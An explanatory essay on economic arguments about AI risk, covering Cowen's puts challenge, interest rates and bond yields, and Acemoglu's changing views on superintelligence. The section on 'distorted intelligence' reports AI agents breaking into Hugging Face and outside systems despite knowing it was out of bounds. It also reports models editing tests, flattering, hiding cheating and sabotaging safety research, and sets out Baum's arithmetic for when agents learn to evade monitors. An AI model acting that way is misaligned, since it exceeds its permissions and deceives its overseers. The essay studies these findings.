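| Everyone dies overnight | Nothing anyone can spend | Nothing anyone can spend |
| Shares stay flat, then fall 60% in a slow crisis | $200,000 | $325,000 |
| Shares rise 25% a year, then people lose control of AI while prices are still high | $1,526,000 | $1,501,000 |

The puts help only in the slow crisis, where they pay $150,000, thirty times the cost of the last batch. In the boom they expire worthless every year, and she is rich on paper when people lose control. If she had sold $500,000 of shares short at the start, the boom would have cost her just over $1 million, so buying puts is much better advice than the short selling in the original question.

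Even in a slow crisis, the price has to fall quickly for puts to pay. If shares dropped 15% a year for four years, they would lose 48% of their value, but none of the puts bought each year would pay, because each new batch starts from a lower price. Longer contracts cost more, and exchanges seldom list any that run beyond a few years. The investor also needs somebody to pay her and something to buy with the money. In 1914, London bond prices hardly moved until the last ten days of July. Then war broke out, and the New York Stock Exchange closed for about four months.

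Whether the puts are worth buying depends on how likely the slow crisis is. Their price already covers ordinary crashes like the one in 2008, and sellers of such options have usually charged more than they paid out. Suppose our investor thinks there is a 1% chance each year of an AI catastrophe, or about 10% over a decade, and that every such catastrophe would begin with a 60% crash. That belief adds $1,500 to the expected value of puts that cost her $5,000. If half the catastrophes would be sudden or arrive during a boom, it adds $750. She might still buy the puts, since money is worth more in a crisis, but declining them would be no obvious mistake. Someone who sees a 10% chance every year, with a visible crisis first, should value the same puts at an extra $15,000 and buy them. Cowen's challenge is a good one for that person but weak for most of the surveyed AI researchers, whose estimates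 are lower and who may expect a catastrophe without a crash first.

Rohit Krishnan, who writes the newsletter Strange Loop Canon, initially sided with Cowen. He points out that an investor with an unpopular fear makes money only if other investors come to share it in time. So people who refuse to buy and renew puts must believe that they are right and that they can't convince anyone else before the catastrophe, which is a strange thing to believe while campaigning to convince everyone. But Krishnan warns that an investor can run out of money while waiting for others to agree. He concedes that people who expect doom to arrive without warning have no bet available, although he thinks their belief is unfalsifiable. He suggests that worried people with a few million dollars ask a bank to write a custom contract that pays out if AI causes a collapse.

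Cowen says that few worriers, if any, hold such puts, but he offers no data. Even if he is right, people often don't insure against things they sincerely fear. Most California homeowners have no earthquake insurance, and hardly anyone concludes from this that they doubt the risk. Proof that every worrier was insincere would also not be evidence about the danger itself, which depends on what AI systems will do.

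### Worriers who expect a boom

Matthew Yglesias, who writes the newsletter *Slow Boring*, answered Cowen in September. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) says the investment advice he has had from people worried about AI safety was mostly bullish. He took their advice to buy Nvidia, but not their advice to get a job at Anthropic and be paid in stock. Some recommended call options on index funds, a bet that pays off if the market rises sharply.

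Yglesias explains this by separating two of the worriers' beliefs, that AI will transform the economy and that it has a real chance of causing human extinction. The belief about extinction shapes their politics, but the belief about the economy matters more for their investments. To an investor, the opposite of their position is that AI is a bubble. Yglesias admits it is "a little embarrassing" that their view is not easier to tell apart from optimism.

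He predicted that Cowen, who had already replied to this kind of argument, would not be satisfied. Cowen called long positions "easy bets" because their owners can be totally wrong about AI and still earn a normal return. Cowen is right that a profit on Nvidia is no evidence that AI is deadly. But his challenge was about whether worriers invest in line with their beliefs, and someone who expects a long boom that ends abruptly does that by owning shares.

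Owning AI shares can also be a hedge. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, describes an economy in which AI may suddenly improve, raising total output by half while halving a typical household's share of it. The household's consumption then falls by a quarter, since half of 1.5 is 0.75. Shares in AI companies do well in that event, so people who fear for their livelihoods buy them as insurance and push up their price. The insurance is only partial because founders and early investors own much of AI and the household can't buy their stakes.

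If the yearly chance of a leap is 1% and there is no risk of extinction, AI shares in the model sell for 26.5 times their dividends and other shares for 13.3 times. If each leap has a 20% chance of killing everyone, the figures fall to 20.5 and 12.0. The risk of extinction lowers the price of AI shares because their value as insurance against lost income disappears if everyone dies. High prices for AI shares could come from hope or from fear of losing income, and in this model they can stay high despite a sizeable risk of extinction.

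Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write nearly all of the paper from his outline. In a preface he wrote himself, he says that one proposition, about households that would block AI development, is wrong as written. The prices above don't depend on that proposition, but they do depend on numbers the paper assumes, so they illustrate a mechanism and aren't estimates.

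### What interest rates would do

Cowen's challenge is aimed at individuals who worry about AI, but a related argument applies to investors as a whole. It starts from the efficient market hypothesis, the claim that prices already reflect what the public knows. If a bond were too expensive given the available information, people could profit by selling it, and they would keep selling until the profit was gone. Three economists, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, applied this idea to AI in January 2023. They wrote that today's price is almost certainly wrong, but that nobody knows in which direction.

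Markets can react quickly. On the day the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, investors singled out Morton Thiokol, which had made the booster rockets, and sold its shares. An official commission took months to confirm that a booster was at fault.

Chow and colleagues looked at real interest rates, which are adjusted for inflation, instead of share prices, because high share prices for AI companies can't show that investors fear extinction. People save less if they expect to be dead next year, or so rich that an extra dollar will hardly matter. In both cases there is less money to borrow, so real interest rates rise. A standard formula combines the two effects.

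r = ρ + δ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, and ρ is impatience, the extra return people want just for waiting. The yearly chance that everyone dies is δ, and the yearly growth in consumption per person is g. Finally, θ measures how much people dislike uneven consumption over time. When θ is high, people who expect to be richer later are keener to spend now, so growth raises the interest rate more. The 2023 post counted δ as part of ρ, but the later academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), treats it separately.

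Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1% and θ at 1. With ordinary growth of 2% and no danger of extinction, the interest rate r is 1 + 0 + 2, or 3%. If AI raises growth to 30%, r rises to 31%. If growth stays at 2% but there is a 2% chance of extinction every year, r is 1 + 2 + 2, or 5%. That yearly risk adds up to about a 45% chance of extinction over thirty years, yet it raises the interest rate by only two points.

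At the end of 2022 the real rate on thirty-year American government bonds was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues calculated that if investors had seen even odds of transformative AI by 2027, that rate would have been 13 percentage points higher. They concluded that investors put a very low probability on AI transforming the world within ten years, for good or ill. If investors were wrong, betting that rates would rise could easily make $1 trillion in Treasury bonds alone. At least one worried researcher, Paul Christiano, had made that bet. He had written that he was short thirty-year government bonds.

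This argument has the same weakness as Cowen's. Efficient markets depend on people profiting from others' mistakes, but someone who correctly predicts sudden extinction never gets paid. Chow and colleagues reply that people worried about extinction could borrow money. If you think there is a 50% chance that everyone will be dead next year, and the interest rate is zero, you expect to repay an average of $5 for every $10 you borrow, because half the time nobody is left to collect. You would want to keep borrowing until the rate reached 100%, whether or not anyone else came to agree with you.

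The logic is sound for one person, but banks limit how much they lend, and interest rates reflect the beliefs of everyone with money. A few thousand frightened researchers borrowing as much as they could would not move the market for Treasury bonds, of which private investors held about $17 trillion at the time. Low rates are therefore good evidence that most investors did not expect doom, but weaker evidence that they had looked into the risk.

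The link between growth and interest rates is also less certain than the formula suggests. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not one thing. Chow and colleagues grant that if growth keeps bringing new goods that people badly want, an extra dollar stays valuable and rates needn't rise. Uncertainty about growth also lowers rates, because people who may become much richer or much poorer save as a precaution. With θ at 2 and a standard deviation of ten percentage points in yearly growth, this would lower r by two percentage points, enough to cancel the effect of a 2% yearly chance of extinction.

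Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has reached opposite conclusions in two papers about how advanced AI would affect interest rates. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households compete to build up wealth because the wealthiest will control the most AI labor when advanced AI arrives, and this competition raises interest rates years in advance. In the second paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the rate on safe bonds falls to near zero. AI shifts wealth toward owners of risky assets, and buyers of safe bonds expect to be poorer. The effect of extinction risk is simpler, since a higher chance of death raises rates in every model that Chow and colleagues considered.

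In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin was still being asked why interest rates did not reflect Silicon Valley's hopes for growth.

### Bond yields around new AI models

Another way to learn what investors believe is to watch how bonds respond to AI news. Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) first did this for models released in 2023 and 2024. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. It tracks the yields, or yearly returns, on ordinary and inflation-linked US Treasury bonds from thirty trading days before each release to thirty days after. If investors took each release as a sign that extinction or explosive growth was nearer, yields should rise according to the formula.

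Yields fell, for some bonds by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point, and the drop lasted about six weeks. To test whether this was a coincidence, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the exercise 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. After adjusting for the number of bonds examined, they found that chance alone would produce results this extreme about 4% of the time within fifteen trading days of a release. Over the full thirty days, the figure was 13%, which is too high to rule out chance. A second kind of test gave weaker results for both periods.

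The drop in yields was concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their median date for general AI closer. Yields did not change significantly around the other 13. The main result remains statistically significant when any one release is removed, but not when certain pairs or trios are. Sixteen of the 30 release dates fell in 2025, so many of the periods studied overlap, and other news may account for part of the effect. Nvidia's shares and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, showed no clear pattern.

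In the formula, a fall in r means lower expected growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. With θ at 2, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points, or did some of each. The second figure is double the first because θ doubles the effect of growth on r. "Extreme outcome" covers extinction and a world so rich that money no longer matters, because a bond is worthless to its owner in either case.

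The second explanation is hard to believe on its own. It would mean that the yearly chance of an extreme outcome fell by 2.9 percentage points over 30 releases, so it must have been at least 2.9% to begin with. That is nearly 60% over thirty years, and investors would have had to believe it before most of them had heard of ChatGPT. Extinction would also make ordinary and inflation-linked Treasury bonds equally worthless, so a change in its probability can't by itself change the ratio between their prices, yet that ratio did move for long-term bonds.

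Andrews and Farboodi call their estimates surprisingly large and consider other explanations. AI may be moving wealth to rich people who save more of it, or making bond buyers expect to be poorer, as in Maresca's second paper. Good news about AI might also make the US government look more likely to repay its debts, but the price of insurance against an American default hardly changed around the releases. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) reports the further puzzle that yields fell around the release of closed models, which only the company that built them can run, but rose around the release of open ones, which anybody can download.

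When an earlier version of the study came out, Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered its title question "No". Andrews and Farboodi conclude the opposite from much the same evidence, because investors who thought AI was unimportant would have had no reason to react to it. Their reading is better, but it concerns AI's importance in general. The study does not show whether investors became more or less afraid of extinction.

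### How much of the risk a price could show

Prices can show that most investors don't expect extinction soon. If investors generally believed there was a 10% chance of extinction each year, real interest rates would be above 10%. In the data Chow and colleagues used, which go back to 1985, real rates never passed 5%.

Smaller risks are much harder to detect in interest rates. A 10% chance of extinction spread over thirty years is about 0.35% a year, which adds about a third of a percentage point to r. The simple formula is off by more than that even without AI. Chow and colleagues found that it predicted a real rate of 2.8% in a world with no prospect of transformative AI, when the actual rate was 1.6%. Rates also move for many other reasons. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) shows big jumps in the yields on inflation-linked bonds after President Trump's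 "Liberation Day" tariffs and again after the start of the war with Iran.

Interest rates are also nearly useless for telling a good future from a fatal one. In one calculation, Chow and colleagues assumed that transformative AI was fairly likely within thirty years and varied the chance that it would be misaligned and kill everyone rather than make people rich. The thirty-year rate was 5.8% when that chance was zero and 6.3% when it was 100%.

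People also have little reason to work out which of these worlds is more likely so they can trade on it. A reader of *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, an appendix to the 2023 post, observed that investment firms pay analysts to find mispriced shares because their clients can profit from them. No firm pays an analyst to estimate whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10% so that clients can decide whether to spend their money now.

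## Acemoglu on superintelligence, from "distraction" to "distorted intelligence"

In 2021 Acemoglu complained twice that fears about superintelligence were a distraction, first in an essay on a philosopher's book about human extinction and then in the *Washington Post*. He has since changed his mind about what AI can do, and in September 2026 he argued that nobody should rely on the most advanced models until they are safe to use. But he still thinks that people who fear superintelligence have misunderstood the problem.

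### The essay on Toby Ord

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated the threats to humanity's survival over the next hundred years, putting the risk from AI at one in ten, from climate change at one in 1,000, and from asteroids and comets at one in a million. Acemoglu responded in an essay for Project Syndicate. The Khaleej Times ran it on May 31, 2021, under the headline *Artificial superintelligence beyond our control poses great risk*, which fits Ord's view better than Acemoglu's. A longer version, *The right way to worry*, gives Ord's figure for AI as one in six, but that is his total for all existential risks.

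Acemoglu's main objection is to how Ord ranks survival against other goods. He thinks Ord always prefers a future with less existential risk, whatever else is wrong with that future. Economists call this kind of ranking lexicographic because it works like a dictionary, where "azure" comes before "baby" whatever their later letters are.

He then supposes that enslaving most of humankind for several centuries would make extinction much less likely. Anyone with a lexicographic ranking would have to accept this, since people might still flourish afterward. Acemoglu rejects that choice, as nearly everyone would.

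Ord would refuse too. In *The Precipice* he warns against fanaticism and against dropping ordinary moral rules because the stakes are high. His best-known complaint about spending is that humanity spends more on ice cream than on making sure its own technology doesn't destroy it. Someone who put survival above everything else would ask for far more than that amount.

Still, people can reach nearly the same conclusion by ordinary multiplication. Suppose ten trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives, and each of them counts as much as a person alive today. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 would then save 100 million lives on average, so almost any sacrifice by the present generation seems justified. Acemoglu misnames this kind of reasoning, but he is right to distrust it.

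He also has a better argument against Ord, but he only sketches it. Ord believes humanity is in an unusually dangerous period, which may end once its wisdom catches up with its power. Acemoglu sees no evidence that this can happen and expects controlling dangerous technology to be a constant struggle. In the longer version he cites the near miss of the Cuban missile crisis and Fritz Haber, the Nobel-winning chemist who developed chemical weapons and urged the German army to use them in the First World War.

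If Acemoglu is right about this, preventing extinction this century does much less good than Ord hopes. The philosopher David Thorstad later worked out why. If the risk is one in six in every century, forever, humanity survives five more centuries on average, and removing all of this century's risk adds just one. But if the danger ends after this century, and people who get through it can expect a total of 10,000 centuries, removing this century's risk adds about 1,700 on average. So a pessimist about human wisdom has less reason than Ord to put preventing extinction first for the sake of future generations.

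That argument does not apply to people who are already alive. About eight billion people would die in an extinction this century, however short the rest of history would have been. At Ord's odds of one in ten, the expected toll is 800 million deaths, and at one in 1,000 it is eight million. Pessimism about whether societies can control what they invent is also a reason to think extinction is more likely.

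Acemoglu's case for ignoring superintelligence therefore depends more on his forecast than on his ethics. He thought it unlikely that superintelligence would emerge "anytime soon" and even less likely that it would destroy civilization. He gave no figures for these judgments and didn't explain them in this essay.

### The Washington Post article and Scott Alexander's reply

In the *Washington Post* that July, Acemoglu did give a brief reason. He wrote that nearly all progress in AI had been on narrow tasks and that AI was nowhere near "true reasoning". He argued that people should be afraid "not of what AI might become, but of what it is now". He described AI taking jobs, distorting public debate and helping the Chinese government watch the Uyghurs. He concluded that readers should recognize these harms and "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence".

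Scott Alexander quoted these passages in his Astral Codex Ten post *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* and objected that the fact that AI is dangerous now is no reason to think it won't be dangerous later. Climate change already contributes to hurricanes and wildfires, but that doesn't mean it can't cause famines by 2100.

Alexander is right about the logic. If anything, harm today is weak evidence of more harm later, because it shows that companies will release products that hurt people and that governments are slow to stop them. Acemoglu had made a similar point in his essay on Ord, writing that a technology industry bent on automation and surveillance was a poor foundation for dealing with longer-term risks.

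Alexander also questioned how much AI was harming workers in 2021. Acemoglu had cited his own paper, which found that workplaces more exposed to AI hired fewer people for non-AI jobs. But it found no discernible effect on employment or wages across whole occupations or industries, so it was weak evidence for the harm he wanted readers to worry about instead of a speculative one.

Alexander then distinguished the misuse of AI from the risk of superintelligence, which Acemoglu had not done. People have always used new technology to do harm more efficiently. Electricity, for example, powers hospitals but also the fences around prison camps. A superintelligence would be a new kind of actor whose values its makers only partly control, so rules against misuse wouldn't be enough.

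Alexander overstated his case when he wrote that the article's only argument was that AI does bad things now. The line about "true reasoning" is another argument, and many computer scientists would have agreed with it in 2021. It is less convincing now, and Acemoglu no longer makes it. In August 2026 he told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, that people must have their "head in the sand" to think AI is still a stochastic parrot, a system that strings likely words together without understanding them. He praised the progress in coding and science and models' new ability to prove mathematical results. He also rejected "some inchoate belief that everything will work out fine".

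### Whether one worry crowds out another

On the most charitable reading, Acemoglu was writing about priorities in both 2021 articles. In the essay on Ord, he reasoned that if people can attend to only so much, public debate should concentrate on the problems AI is already causing. One Astral Codex Ten reader defended him on these grounds and called it a waste for so many smart and wealthy people to work on a scenario that might be impossible. Another thought Acemoglu had wrongly assumed that people who talk about one problem must be neglecting the others.

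Researchers can test whether talk of existential risk distracts people from AI's immediate harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, and others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them much more.

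That is good evidence against the distraction argument as a claim about public opinion. But it comes from people answering a survey just after reading headlines, and they gave up nothing by worrying. A senator with an hour for AI this week has to choose how to use it, and a foundation can't give the same dollar to research on superintelligence and to research on biased hiring software.

Erich Grunewald looked for effects of that kind in late 2023, after extinction had become front-page news. He examined new policies, web searches, the followings of people who campaign about AI's present harms, and donations to their organizations. He found no sign that the focus on extinction had hurt these campaigners. He acknowledged that none of this evidence was conclusive, because nobody knows how much attention they would have had without the extinction warnings. Alarm about extinction may have made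 AI in general more prominent and so benefited everyone working on it.

Later events haven't supported the distraction argument either. At the Paris summit in February 2025, governments turned away from existential risk, as Acemoglu had wanted the public to do. In his column about the summit, *Will We Squander the AI Opportunity?* (2025), he still complained that AI was developing in the wrong direction. One summit could hardly have changed that, but fear of superintelligence doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle to changing it.

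### Why he objects to the idea of AGI

After the *Washington Post* article, Acemoglu began to criticize AGI as a goal as well as a forecast. *How AI Fails Us*, a paper he wrote with Divya Siddarth, Danielle Allen and others in late 2021, argues that intelligence is something people exercise together, and that trying to build a machine that thinks on its own is unproductive and dangerous. According to the paper, pursuing that goal encourages companies to measure progress by how well machines imitate people, and concentrates power in a small group of engineers. The paper favors projects that help people cooperate, such as Wikipedia and Taiwan's experiments with digital democracy.

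In an August 2024 Project Syndicate column, *The AI Safety Debate Is All Wrong*, Acemoglu argued that worrying about AGI makes AI seem human and leads people to focus on the wrong targets. He thought they should worry more about the people who control AI and what they use it for.

Bostrom and Ord don't need to treat AI as human, though some talk about AI does. Neither the racing-game agent nor Bostrom's paper-clip machine has human motives. Acemoglu himself wrote of an "evil superintelligence" in the 2021 essay, and he called Ord's term, "unaligned AI", a euphemism. Ord's term is more accurate because a machine can be dangerous without being evil.

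Acemoglu has nonetheless called AI "one of the gravest threats that humanity has ever faced", in a column quoted by MIT News. He was more concerned that AI would weaken people's ability to learn, experiment, share what they know and find meaning in what they do, and wrote that rule by superintelligent machines may not be the main danger.

If that loss became permanent, it would be an existential catastrophe by the usual definition, since people would no longer be able to shape their own future. It is close to what Kulveit, Douglas and their coauthors call gradual disempowerment. Acemoglu doesn't use the term "existential risk" for it, and he believes people can still change course. But his skepticism is mainly about superintelligence as a route to catastrophe.

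He returned to the subject in July 2026 with *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, an essay that Huxiu (2026) published in Chinese. He asked readers to restrain their excitement and their extreme fear, including the fear that AI will exterminate or enslave humanity, because both mislead people about how to develop AI. Human and artificial intelligence are so different, he argued, that combining them makes more sense than having one imitate the other. He gave four reasons why companies pursue full automation anyway.

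- Their existing businesses sell software and advertising.
- A few large firms dominate the market and keep newcomers out.
- Many people in the industry have an ideological attachment to superhuman machines and AGI.
- Technology leaders underrate human skills.

The only one of these causes that involves superintelligence is the hope of building it. If Acemoglu is right about the causes, persuading the public to stop fearing superintelligence would do little to change what companies build.

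Doubt about AGI also underlies his economic forecasts. In June he told Fortune that huge productivity gains from automation would need "something close to AGI".

### Distorted intelligence

Break-ins by AI agents in 2026 gave Acemoglu a new reason to write about AI safety. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic's also broke into outside systems. The AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research estimated that roughly 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Business Scores Rose as AI Teams' Ethics Lagged* (2026). Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had resigned or, as Acemoglu put it, "(finally!)" admitted that the AI race was irresponsible.

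Acemoglu published his explanation in late September as *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*, and Social Europe reprinted it in October as *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*. In a passage that appears in Agenda Magasin's Norwegian translation, *Forvrengt intelligens på KI-fronten* (2026), he says most people see the attack as a supercar developing a will of its own and wanting to take the wheel because it drives better than its owner. He suspects the car instead has an impressive engine but steering and brakes that don't work.

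He blames reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts a task many times and a person or a program scores each attempt. Software then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, to make high-scoring behavior more likely. But the score is only a stand-in for what the developers want. Suppose a coding agent earns points when its program passes a set of tests. It can earn the same points by writing a program that works or by editing the file that contains the tests, which may be easier.

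Acemoglu's examples of these stand-ins include user approval, engagement, benchmark scores and the share of simple tasks completed. Each rewards behavior its designers didn't want. A model rewarded for approval learns to flatter, and one rewarded for finishing tasks learns to cheat and hide it. He writes that social media companies also pursued a few narrow measures, and that the same mistake could do far more harm with systems as capable as today's.

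Economists have studied this problem in people for decades. In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when an employer can measure only part of a job, a large bonus for that part draws effort away from the rest. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, have less reason to spend time encouraging curiosity or creative thinking, so a flat salary can get better work out of them.

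The agents that attacked Hugging Face recorded some of their reasoning. Acemoglu quotes one that noted the attack went beyond what it was supposed to do, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Anthropic attributed its own incidents to "recklessness" in pursuing a task.

So far this is the standard account of misalignment. Acemoglu's own hypothesis is about companies that keep adjusting the weights of one large model to do many jobs, instead of building separate systems for work such as law and mathematics. He suspects that each round of adjustment leads to a kind of overfitting, in which the model fits its training so closely that it does worse elsewhere. The model gains a skill but may become less reliable at other things, in ways nobody can predict. He admits that nobody can know this for sure, because the models are so complex and opaque.

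Experiments give him some support. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure computer code without warning the user. The model then gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code. Later that year, researchers at Anthropic found that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks would also sabotage safety research. Narrow training can clearly make a model behave worse on very different tasks. But both teams study AI safety, and they treat such results as a reason to worry more about powerful systems.

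There is less evidence for the rest of Acemoglu's claim, that these models are "a brittle house of cards" and will break down as people ask more of them. The attack on Hugging Face required a great deal of skill. The comparison with a car also doesn't fit the attack very well, because a car with bad brakes doesn't know that it should stop. METR's investigation, which Acemoglu links to, found that the agents knew the attack was out of bounds and sometimes had ethical hesitations, but rarely let these stop them.

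### Whether better training would fix it

Acemoglu sees no "compelling evidence" that models will escape human control if companies train and monitor them better. In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) also traces the Hugging Face attack to reward training but is much less confident that more training would help.

In Baum's argument, an agent gets a reward for finishing a task and a penalty if a monitor catches it breaking a safety rule, but the monitor misses some violations. Training favors breaking the rule whenever doing so gives a higher average reward, after subtracting penalties, than following it.

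Suppose an agent gains 100 points for finishing a task and loses 200 for getting caught breaking the rules. If it obeys the rules, it finishes 10% of the time and averages 10 points. If it breaks them, it finishes 90% of the time and gets caught 30% of the time, so it averages 90 minus 60, or 30 points. Training therefore pushes the agent toward breaking the rules. If the developers improved the monitor until it caught half of all violations, breaking the rules would lose 10 points on average, and the agent would learn to obey. But the agent may also get better at hiding violations. If the monitor catches only 20% of them, breaking the rules averages 50 points. With these numbers, obeying scores higher only if the monitor catches more than 40% of violations.

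Baum concludes that more training of the current kind can make a system less safe. Teaching the model good values separately may not solve this, because a model that can tell the two kinds of training apart may learn to follow the rules in one and ignore them in the other. Better monitors help, but they lead to a contest between monitor and agent. If the agent is capable enough, losing that contest even once might be disastrous. Baum thus begins with a diagnosis much like Acemoglu's and arrives at a worry close to Ord's.

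"Better trained" could mean trained differently. Acemoglu wants simpler measures that are harder to game, and models limited to clearly defined areas such as legal work. He recognizes that companies are more likely to build specialized applications that use only some of a general model's abilities.

If distortion comes from giving one model many goals, a model with one job should have less of it. Restricting what a model can do also limits the damage when it fails. A system that can only draft contracts may still game its targets, but the result is a bad contract, which a lawyer can catch. A specialized application protects less if the general model underneath can still write an attack on a server, because safety then depends entirely on the limits placed on that model.

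### Gans's reply

In early October Acemoglu began posting a daily question about AI on Twitter. The first asked whether the problem was superintelligence or distorted intelligence. Joshua Gans, a University of Toronto economist who had written about the paper-clip machine years earlier, answered each question and collected the results in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026).

Gans mainly objects that Acemoglu offers a false choice between superintelligence and distorted intelligence. Bostrom's paper-clip machine pursued a badly specified goal in ways nobody authorized, and it was superintelligent. Such systems are "super AND distorted", Gans writes, and that combination is what people in AI safety have always feared.

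Acemoglu's answer would probably depend on his definition of intelligence. In his question he wrote that plants and insects pursue goals largely on their own, yet nobody considers them intelligent. He thinks real intelligence is general and well adapted to its surroundings. By that definition, a machine that ruins the world to make paper clips isn't superintelligent, because it has badly misjudged what its makers wanted. It would still be just as dangerous, since even locusts can strip a field without being intelligent in Acemoglu's sense. The argument for existential risk requires only a system that is very good at achieving its goals and has the wrong ones.

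Gans also rejects the remedy. He says that Acemoglu wants "walls on use" rather than guardrails in training, and would treat AI systems like lab-made pathogens. This isn't quite fair, since simpler measures would change training. But Gans raises a serious objection to the walls. If governments or companies had kept AI in safe areas from the start, he argues, most of its present uses wouldn't exist and most people would never have heard of it. Startups would have had no chance, and only a few organizations would have been allowed to experiment. Gans acknowledges an interest here, since he has his own AI startup. He adds that Acemoglu's latest book criticizes this kind of top-down engineering when it is applied to people.

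The objection is strongest against walls around every AI system. It is weaker against walls around only the few most capable ones, especially agents that can act on other people's computers, because students and small companies could still experiment with the rest. Acemoglu's car analogy also implies that the walls could be removed, since regulators allow a car on the road once it passes its tests.

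Gans would rather deal with problems after they appear. He is optimistic because people have "managed to learn to live with and manage people with all their distortions". But people can manage one another partly because no one person is vastly more capable than everybody else, and because societies survive most of the harm that individuals do. In his reply to Acemoglu's diagnosis, Gans says that a system could be both superintelligent and distorted. Such a system might be vastly more capable than everybody else and might do harm that a society could not survive, which weakens Gans's case against Acemoglu's remedy.

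### How far Acemoglu has moved

Acemoglu is now much closer to the people he criticized than he was in 2021, when he told readers to stop worrying about superintelligence. In September 2026 he wrote that preventing "superintelligent rogue AI" was a "more urgent challenge" than making AI serve society as a whole, although both mattered. He also accepts that AI systems already pursue aims their makers didn't intend, which is the second of the four steps in the argument for existential risk. For example, raising the probability of that step from 30% to 90% and leaving the others unchanged triples the estimated risk.

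On policy, he may be stricter than some of them. The company leaders who called for a slower pace still meant to release new models, which Acemoglu compares to cars that aren't fit for the road. He and Todd Lensman had earlier developed an economic model in which society should adopt a risky new technology slowly.

Acemoglu and safety researchers still disagree about where the technology is going. Acemoglu thinks that companies are building systems that will malfunction more as people demand more of them. Safety researchers expect the systems to get better at whatever they are pursuing, including evading their monitors. Experience should eventually show which prediction is more accurate. If Acemoglu is right, misbehaving models should also be getting worse at their work, and better training and monitoring should reduce both problems. If Baum is right, violations will become harder to detect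 as models improve. The skill and persistence of the agents that attacked Hugging Face support the safety researchers' prediction, though this is only one incident.

The other disagreement is about who should be in charge. When told that AI must follow human objectives, Acemoglu asks which humans and whose objectives, since the leaders of AI companies don't want the same things as American workers or people in poor countries. Cowen interviewed him in July 2026 for the Conversations with Tyler episode *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite (Ep. 286)*, and they discussed whether open-source models make AI less likely to centralize power.

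In the second question Gans reprints, Acemoglu argues that if AI is even half as important as people say, democratic institutions should decide its direction. He considers the arguments for leaving it to experts: politics is too polarized, most citizens don't understand the technology, competition between companies and countries will keep it on a good course, and today's AI leaders are ethical enough to trust. He finds much of this unconvincing and answers that a big decision can sometimes bring a divided society together.

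Many people in AI safety also worry about who will control the technology. But if they found a way to make a superintelligence do exactly what its makers intended, Ord's main fear would be gone, while Acemoglu would still question the makers' right to decide.

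## Acemoglu's forecast for productivity and his fears for workers

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) forecast that AI would raise total factor productivity in the United States by at most 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. Total factor productivity measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labor and capital. Goldman Sachs had predicted in 2023 that AI would raise world output by 7% over ten years, and some people in Silicon Valley expected far more.

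### How Acemoglu gets 0.66%

Acemoglu uses a task model, which treats production as a set of tasks that either people or machines carry out. An accountant, for example, enters receipts, checks totals and calms clients upset about their tax bills. AI may be good at entering receipts but bad at calming clients, so he asks which tasks it will take over rather than which jobs.

In 2023 Tyna Eloundou and her colleagues rated the tasks in American jobs by whether a language model, or software built around one, could at least halve the time they take. Acemoglu began his forecast by using these ratings to calculate that AI could help with tasks worth about 20% of the economy.

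Many of these tasks would cost more to automate than the automation would save. Maja Svanberg and her colleagues at MIT had studied this for computer vision, software that recognizes what is in an image. In their example, a small bakery pays its five bakers about $14,000 a year for the time they spend checking ingredients, much less than a computer vision system would cost. They found that automation would save money on only 23% of the vision work AI could do, measured by wages. Acemoglu applied that figure to AI in general over ten years. Multiplying 20% by 23% gives 4.6% of the economy's tasks.

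Acemoglu relied on two experiments to estimate the saving on each task. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found that professionals with ChatGPT finished writing assignments about 40% faster. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that customer support agents with an AI assistant solved 14% more problems an hour. The average of the two results is 27%. Labor makes up a little over half the cost of these tasks, so saving that share of labor cuts their total cost by about 14.4%.

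The last step uses a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose a country spends 10% of its income on transport, and better engines make transport 20% cheaper. Under Hulten's theorem, productivity rises by 10% times 20%, or 2%. People will also take more trips, but when the change in cost is small, the extra trips add very little because they were almost worth taking before. The theorem assumes that markets work well, so that prices reflect what things cost to make and what they are worth to buyers.

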